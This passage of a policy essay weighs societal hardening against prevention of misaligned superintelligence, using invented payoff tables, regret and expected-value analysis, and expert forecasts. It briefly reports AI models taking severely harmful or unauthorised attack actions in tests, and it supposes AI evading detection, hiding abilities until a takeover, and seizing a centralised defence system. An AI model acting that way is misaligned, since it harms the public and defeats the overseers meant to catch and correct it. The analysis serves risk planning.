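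Incident reports also cover only the cases that somebody found. Anthropic missed its January case for about seven months, although it had complete records of what the model did. An AI that was better at avoiding notice would be less likely to appear in a report, so fewer reports could mean that AI had become safer or harder to catch.

Newer AI models do not reliably behave better than older ones. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. But AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

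The speed of repair is probably the most useful thing to measure. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, AI will be able to handle tasks 2.4 times as long by the time an organisation finishes a six-month repair, but only about 16% longer if the repair takes one month. Testers could track whether repair is keeping pace by attacking the same defended network with each new model while its owners keep repairing it. A level success rate would mean that it was, while a rising one would show defenders that they were losing ground before a superintelligence arrived, at least in hacking.

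## How the choice of futures changes which measures count as no-regret

Tests of current AI are a poor guide to how well hardening would work against a superintelligence, but anyone deciding whether to fund it still has to estimate its value in that case.

### One table and three tests

Suppose a government can fund only one AI programme. It could harden the country with backups, sewage testing and faster patching. Or it could try to prevent a misaligned superintelligence, perhaps by inspecting data centres and limiting the training of the most powerful models. It could also do nothing. The invented values below show each option's net benefit compared with doing nothing, in a world that would otherwise be heading for the future at the top of the column.

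| | Human misuse | Rogue AI of limited ability | Misaligned superintelligence with capable rivals | Unrivalled misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5 | 7 | 5 | −1 |
| Prevention | −1 | 1 | 6 | 19 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hardening does the most good here against a limited rogue AI, which investigators still have time to catch. It fails against an unrivalled superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and the government loses a little money. Prevention loses money in the first column, because limits on the most powerful models don't stop criminals who use ordinary ones, and is most valuable where no defence would work.

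An option is no-regret in the cost-covering sense only if its value isn't negative in any future considered. Hardening meets this condition if the government considers only the first three futures, but not if it adds the fourth. Prevention fails in both cases because its value under human misuse is −1.

An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same column. With three futures, hardening falls short only against a superintelligence with rivals, where it gains 5 and prevention gains 6, so its largest regret is 1. Prevention falls 6 short in each of the first two columns, so its largest regret is 6, and doing nothing has a largest regret of 7. In the fourth future, the best option gains 19 and hardening loses 1, so adding that future raises hardening's largest regret to 20, while prevention's stays at 6. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret would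 therefore choose hardening with three futures but switch to prevention once the fourth is added.

Expected value also takes account of how likely each future is. Let p be the probability of the fourth future, and suppose the other three are equally likely. The expected values are

hardening: (1 − p) × 17/3 − p

prevention: (1 − p) × 2 + 19p.

These are equal when p = 11/71, or about 15.5%. If only one measure can be chosen, hardening is better below that value and prevention is better above it. Hardening still beats doing nothing until p exceeds 85%.

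A measure fails the cost-covering test if it loses even a penny in one future, however unlikely that future is. The regret test also ignores probability, so adding a far-fetched future with huge gains or losses can overturn its result. Expected value avoids both problems, but it needs a probability that people don't agree on.

### Payback, hopeless cases and competition

The −1 in the last column depends on when the takeover happens, because hardening is also useful in the years before it. Suppose the programme costs 10 at the start and saves 4 a year by preventing ordinary ransomware, outbreaks and software failures. It pays for itself after 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 years. If the takeover comes after 2.25 years, the programme has saved 9, which is 1 short of its cost, as in the table. If the takeover comes after four years, the programme has saved 16 and is 6 ahead, so hardening covers its cost in all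 four futures.

Slow installation weakens this argument. If the government takes two years to get the programme working, payback comes after 4.5 years instead of 2.5. Payback also does little to reduce regret. With a takeover after four years, hardening's largest regret falls only from 20 to 13, because prevention would still have been worth 19.

Some futures may be hopeless whatever anyone does. In a fifth future, for example, a superintelligence might take over so soon and so secretly that hardening and prevention are both worth 0. No option has any regret there, and giving this future some probability shrinks every expected value by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. The government can leave such a future out, even if it is likely, because the government's choice makes no difference to what happens in it. A strict cost-covering test handles hopeless futures badly. If the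 world might end next month whatever we do, a new roof would fail the test, as would any other measure that takes longer than a month to pay for itself.

Prevention is worth 19 in the table's fourth future, so that future isn't hopeless. A government that left it out because hardening couldn't help there would also lose the main reason to consider prevention.

Whether a future is hopeless also depends on who is choosing. A hospital manager can't inspect data centres or negotiate treaties, so prevention isn't one of her options. Among the options she does have, hardening falls short of the best by at most 1, in the column where doing nothing would have been slightly better. She can therefore reasonably buy backups, even though the same table supports the government putting prevention first.

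Nearly all of the government's regret of 20 comes from missing out on prevention, since hardening itself loses only 1. This matters only if the government must choose between the two. If it can pay for both and their values add up, the combination is worth 4, 8, 11 and 18 in the four futures. It covers its cost in every future, which neither programme does alone, and its largest regret is 1. The sum is probably too high in the third future, where the programmes would partly do the same job. It may be too low in the fourth, because if prevention works, hospitals will still exist and their backups will keep saving money.

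Hardening and prevention can compete for attention and political will as well as money. Suppose a government thinks the fourth future is 50% likely and already plans to pursue prevention. Adding hardening gains about 2.3 on average. But if campaigning for hardening distracted ministers enough to cut prevention's value in the fourth future by a quarter, the average loss would be about 2.4, slightly more than the gain, so hardening would be worth adding only if the distraction were smaller.

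### Backups, biosurveillance and patching

Offline backups do well on all three counts. If a hospital spends £60,000 setting them up and £10,000 a year maintaining them, and they save it £70,000 a year on average, it gets its money back after one year. The hospital would otherwise spend that money on nurses or scanners, not on inspecting data centres, so the backups divert almost no money from prevention.

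Measures such as backups may also pay back faster as AI improves. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert expected these losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. A backup that prevented the same share of losses would save two or three times as much in 2031 as in 2025. Rapid progress would probably bring a takeover sooner, but the ordinary savings would also build up sooner.

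Biosurveillance works more like insurance. Suppose a national sewage-testing programme costs 1 a year, and each year there is a 3% chance of a pandemic in which an early warning saves 50. The programme is worth 1.5 a year on average, which is more than it costs from the first year. But if a takeover came after three years, there would be a 91% chance that no pandemic had happened and the country had spent 3 for no benefit. We don't usually call fire insurance a mistake when the house doesn't burn down, and it seems reasonable to judge biosurveillance by its average value too.

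Testing for engineered diseases competes to some extent with preventing a takeover. A government has to fund the laboratories, and some of the people who could advise it on engineered diseases could also advise it on AI. But the loss in an early takeover is limited, because most of the spending is annual and stops when the takeover happens. A country that built a huge laboratory complex instead might have spent the money before testing a single sample.

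Patching also has mostly running costs, and it helps almost immediately if criminals are already using the flaw. It competes most directly with prevention for skilled staff. A security engineer who spends the year repairing a supermarket's website can't also spend it securing an AI company's data centre or building monitors that catch rogue agents. At an AI company, though, the same repair can count as both hardening and prevention, because it can stop a thief from stealing a dangerous model and stop the model from escaping. If there aren't enough engineers, AI companies and critical services should come before supermarkets.

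A hospital can treat backups as almost no-regret. For a government, biosurveillance and patching are better described as low-regret, as long as it doesn't give up on prevention to do them.

### Measures that turn harmful

Hardening can make a takeover easier. Suppose a country puts one AI system in charge of defending its power stations, hospitals and banks from hackers. The system is faster than any human team and does very well against criminals. But a superintelligence that seized the system would gain access to all of those services at once, and the system itself would already have that access if it turned out to be misaligned.

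If people value avoiding a takeover at 2,000 on the table's scale, and the AI-run defence raises the risk of one by one percentage point in the fourth future, the expected loss is 20. Four years of ordinary savings at 4 a year would recover only 16. Prevention's value of 19 could come from lowering the risk by one point at a cost of 1, so the AI-run defence would cancel all of its benefit. The government also couldn't dismiss the fourth future as hopeless, because its choice would make that future worse.

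Central surveillance has a similar problem. A system that reads everybody's messages might catch someone planning to release a virus, but whoever controls it, whether a superintelligence or an ordinary dictator, can also use it to find their opponents. In the survey from May and June, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Sewage testing is much safer in this respect, since knowing which viruses are in a city's sewage gives nobody much power over its residents.

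Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recognise that some measures could turn harmful. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they divide policies for resilience into four groups. They call these three "no regret", because they expect them to help whatever AI becomes:

- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press
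- building the capacity to respond, with more technical expertise in government and more research on AI risks
- direct protections, such as early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and encouraging software developers to use AI for defence.

The remaining measures would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They include releasing open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

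Some of these measures are much easier to reverse than others. A government can merge two regulators in a year or so, but nobody can recall an open model after its release. A model's developers would therefore need to be fairly confident about the fourth future before releasing it, whereas a government can experiment with its regulators while that future is still uncertain.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think prevention can backfire. They object to nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. If only a few companies are allowed to build it, thousands of products may rely on the same model, and a flaw in that model exposes all of them. Some companies might also let their AI see more of people's private data so that it can judge which requests are dangerous, giving the AI more power. If these effects made prevention worth −5 against human misuse instead of −1,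 its largest regret would rise from 6 to 10. Prevention would then have the higher expected value only if the fourth future were more than 20% likely, instead of 15%.

### How real positions choose their futures

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly plan for human misuse and accidents. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and they reject impending superintelligence as a way of thinking about AI. They also favour resilience because they think a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They think it should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions are wrong. Backups easily meet this standard because people don't have to believe in superintelligence to want them.

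In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on AI would gain at most a few months, because open models soon catch up with the best ones. They point to the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites with self-spreading programs. The response was to pay people who reported flaws, test software automatically and build better browsers, rather than restrict access to computers. Automatic tools that already found flaws far faster than any human were free to everyone, and they ended up mainly helping defenders.

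This history is encouraging when the attackers are criminals using AI, although Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that schools and hospitals are at real risk now. It is much less relevant to an attacker that is better at hacking than all the defenders combined.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why hardening and prevention compete for political will. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government finds difficult. A president can restrict AI companies with far less help, and this feels satisfying because the burden falls on the companies creating the risk. They warn that governments that neglect resilience will eventually have to impose harsher and less effective restrictions.

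*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that people could keep AI safe by controlling it without aligning it. Most of this disagreement is about whether the last two columns belong in the table, and both sides could accept every number in the first column and still recommend different policies.

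Jackson leaves out extinction for a different reason. He borrows the term "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways their designers never imagined. AI agents have already leaked data and deleted companies' code. Jackson therefore expects frequent AI accidents of various sizes, and thinks debates about extinction and limitless abundance have drawn attention away from the outcomes in between.

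In one of his illustrations, a country that loses the race to advanced AI overtakes the winner because accidents cost it 5% less. Suppose, for example, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cost the winner 98. The winner gains 2 a year, or 20 over a ten-year head start. The more resilient country loses 93.1 to accidents and gains 6.9 a year, so it catches up in just over four years. When benefits and costs are this close, a small improvement in resilience makes a large difference to the net gain.

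Jackson says his choice of scenarios isn't an argument against prevention or for ignoring the extreme scenarios. The middle scenarios might be steps towards them, and so give people an early chance to put useful protections in place. That is plausible if AI first causes a series of worsening accidents, but an AI that behaved perfectly until it was ready to take over would give no warning. He also points out that most of these protections work without anyone knowing who caused an attack, which would have helped the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

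The AGI Rideout strategy focuses on conflict between countries. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to human-level general AI, whatever route the technology takes, and to keep its long-term options open. They don't aim to win the race or slow it down. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, drawing on the ways the superpowers made their nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that can withstand an attack has less reason to panic when a rival gets ahead, and the rival has less reason to attack.

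Making data centres more resilient is sensible if the danger is another government, but it could be harmful if the danger is the AI itself, because it would also protect a rogue AI running in them.

Yudkowsky and Soares build their case almost entirely on the fourth future. They think the race to build superintelligence leads there, that hardening would fail, and that nobody would get a second attempt. An expert in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* takes a similar view. This expert expects AI to surpass human intelligence within about five years unless people change course, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not and would make other work on resilience meaningless.

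Calling hardening "meaningless" goes too far. A backup that saves patients next year will still have saved them whatever happens in ten years, and hardening may also delay or deter a takeover. But the expert's priority on prevention follows from the belief that extinction is more likely than not, which puts the probability of the fourth future far above the 15% at which prevention overtakes hardening in the table.

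This position's weaker point is whether governments would manage to prevent anything. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. The experts weren't very optimistic about any of them, and they grew more sceptical that most were feasible. They rated voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks as most promising. They rated mandatory standards, mandatory audits and restrictions on who may develop AI lowest, although prevention would probably need something like them.

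Governments have become more willing to act since then. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The experts surveyed around that time gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting a release is much easier than preventing superintelligence everywhere, but the suspension shows that governments don't always leave such decisions to companies.

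### Where the weights could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, as insurers do for car crashes, or calculate it from known rules, as poker players do with their odds, so the published figures are personal judgements. Those judgements are still worth examining, because a government that refuses to estimate the probability of the fourth future will usually act as though it were zero.

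The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. The institute also surveys the general public and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events.

In the survey from May and June 2026, they estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

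| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures can't go directly into the table as p. They would include a terrible pandemic that a terrorist started using AI, which belongs under human misuse, and they would leave out an AI takeover in which nearly everyone survived.

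Smaller disasters look much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, which backups, manual controls and patching are meant to address.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers a question closer to takeover, whether AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of them gave a probability of 5% or more, and criticises how the survey framed the question. A more basic problem is that knowing how to build an AI model doesn't make someone good at forecasting the fate of humanity, so a large sample may only measure a common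 opinion more precisely.

Forecasters disagree widely about AI risk, and a median forecast hides this. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to get people with opposing views to persuade each other. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. The groups then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

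Evidence has narrowed disagreement about biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' forecasts converged after they saw one another's answers and the results of the laboratory trial with novices, but nobody can run a similar trial of a takeover.

Biology also provides a rare estimate of how much defences achieve. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts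 to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users getting round their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell DNA to screen customers and orders.

That fall of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average, enough to justify a good deal of spending. But it comes from screening and model safeguards together, and only screening is hardening, so we can't tell from the figure what screening would achieve alone. The figure also applies to novices who are far more capable than those in the trial. And the experts weren't especially good at predicting AI. Most didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

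For takeover, the surveys give several probabilities of disaster but no estimate of how much hardening would reduce them. The fourth column therefore relies on argument much more than the first.

### Choosing when people dispute the probabilities

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for situations like this one. People start with the plans and look for the conditions under which each would fail, instead of agreeing on the most likely future and finding the best plan for it.

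Planners begin by agreeing on what they want, what they could do and what they are unsure about. A computer then works out how each plan performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains that analysts search the results for groups of futures in which a plan does badly. The planners can then change the plan and test it again, or decide that the weakness is worth accepting.

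An early study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 possible futures. Each future was consistent with economic history up to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies performed well across the futures, so people could choose it without first agreeing about the economy.

In the invented table, prevention's value against an unrivalled superintelligence, v, has been 19 so far. If the other three futures are equally likely, prevention is the better single purchase when the probability of this future is above 11 ÷ (3v + 14).

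| Prevention's value in the fourth future (v) | Prevention is better above |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 49 | 7% |
| 99 | 4% |

A reader who doubts that governments could enforce limits on AI would choose a row near the top, while one who gives great weight to everything humanity would lose would choose one near the bottom. So two people who both think the fourth future is 10% likely can still disagree about what to buy.

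If the two groups in the adversarial collaboration used their forecasts as the probability of the fourth future, the concerned group (20%) would prefer prevention if v were above about 14, while the sceptics (0.12%) would prefer it only if v were above about 3,000. They are unlikely to agree on a single purchase, but both can recognise that hospitals should have backups without agreeing on a probability.

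The threshold also depends on giving the other three futures equal weight. If someone thought human misuse was eight times as likely as either a limited rogue AI or a superintelligence with rivals, the threshold for v = 19 would rise from 15% to about 21%.

Hardening is a serious mistake if a misaligned superintelligence gets far ahead of every rival, people could have prevented this, and hardening took away the money or attention they needed to do so. If any of these conditions is missing, the loss is small unless hardening gives the AI something to seize. A government can do more about the third condition than the other two, for example by giving prevention its own budget and staff.

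Planners who use robust decision making still have to choose the futures. They sometimes count the futures in which a plan comes close to the best available. Hardening comes within 1 of the best in three of the four columns, compared with two for prevention. But if planners split human misuse into crime and terrorism, hardening's score becomes four out of five, even though nothing in the world has changed. Dividing the fourth future by its possible causes would raise prevention's score in the same way. Planners should check whether their conclusion holds when they divide the futures differently.

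A government could also start with measures that bring quick benefits and agree beforehand on signs that would make it shift money and staff to prevention. These signs might include one company's AI pulling more than six months ahead of every other, or AI attacks outpacing repairs in tests on a defended network. But a misaligned AI might hide its abilities, and an international agreement could take years to negotiate. Diplomats and inspectors would therefore have to start work before the signs appeared, while the government was still buying backups.
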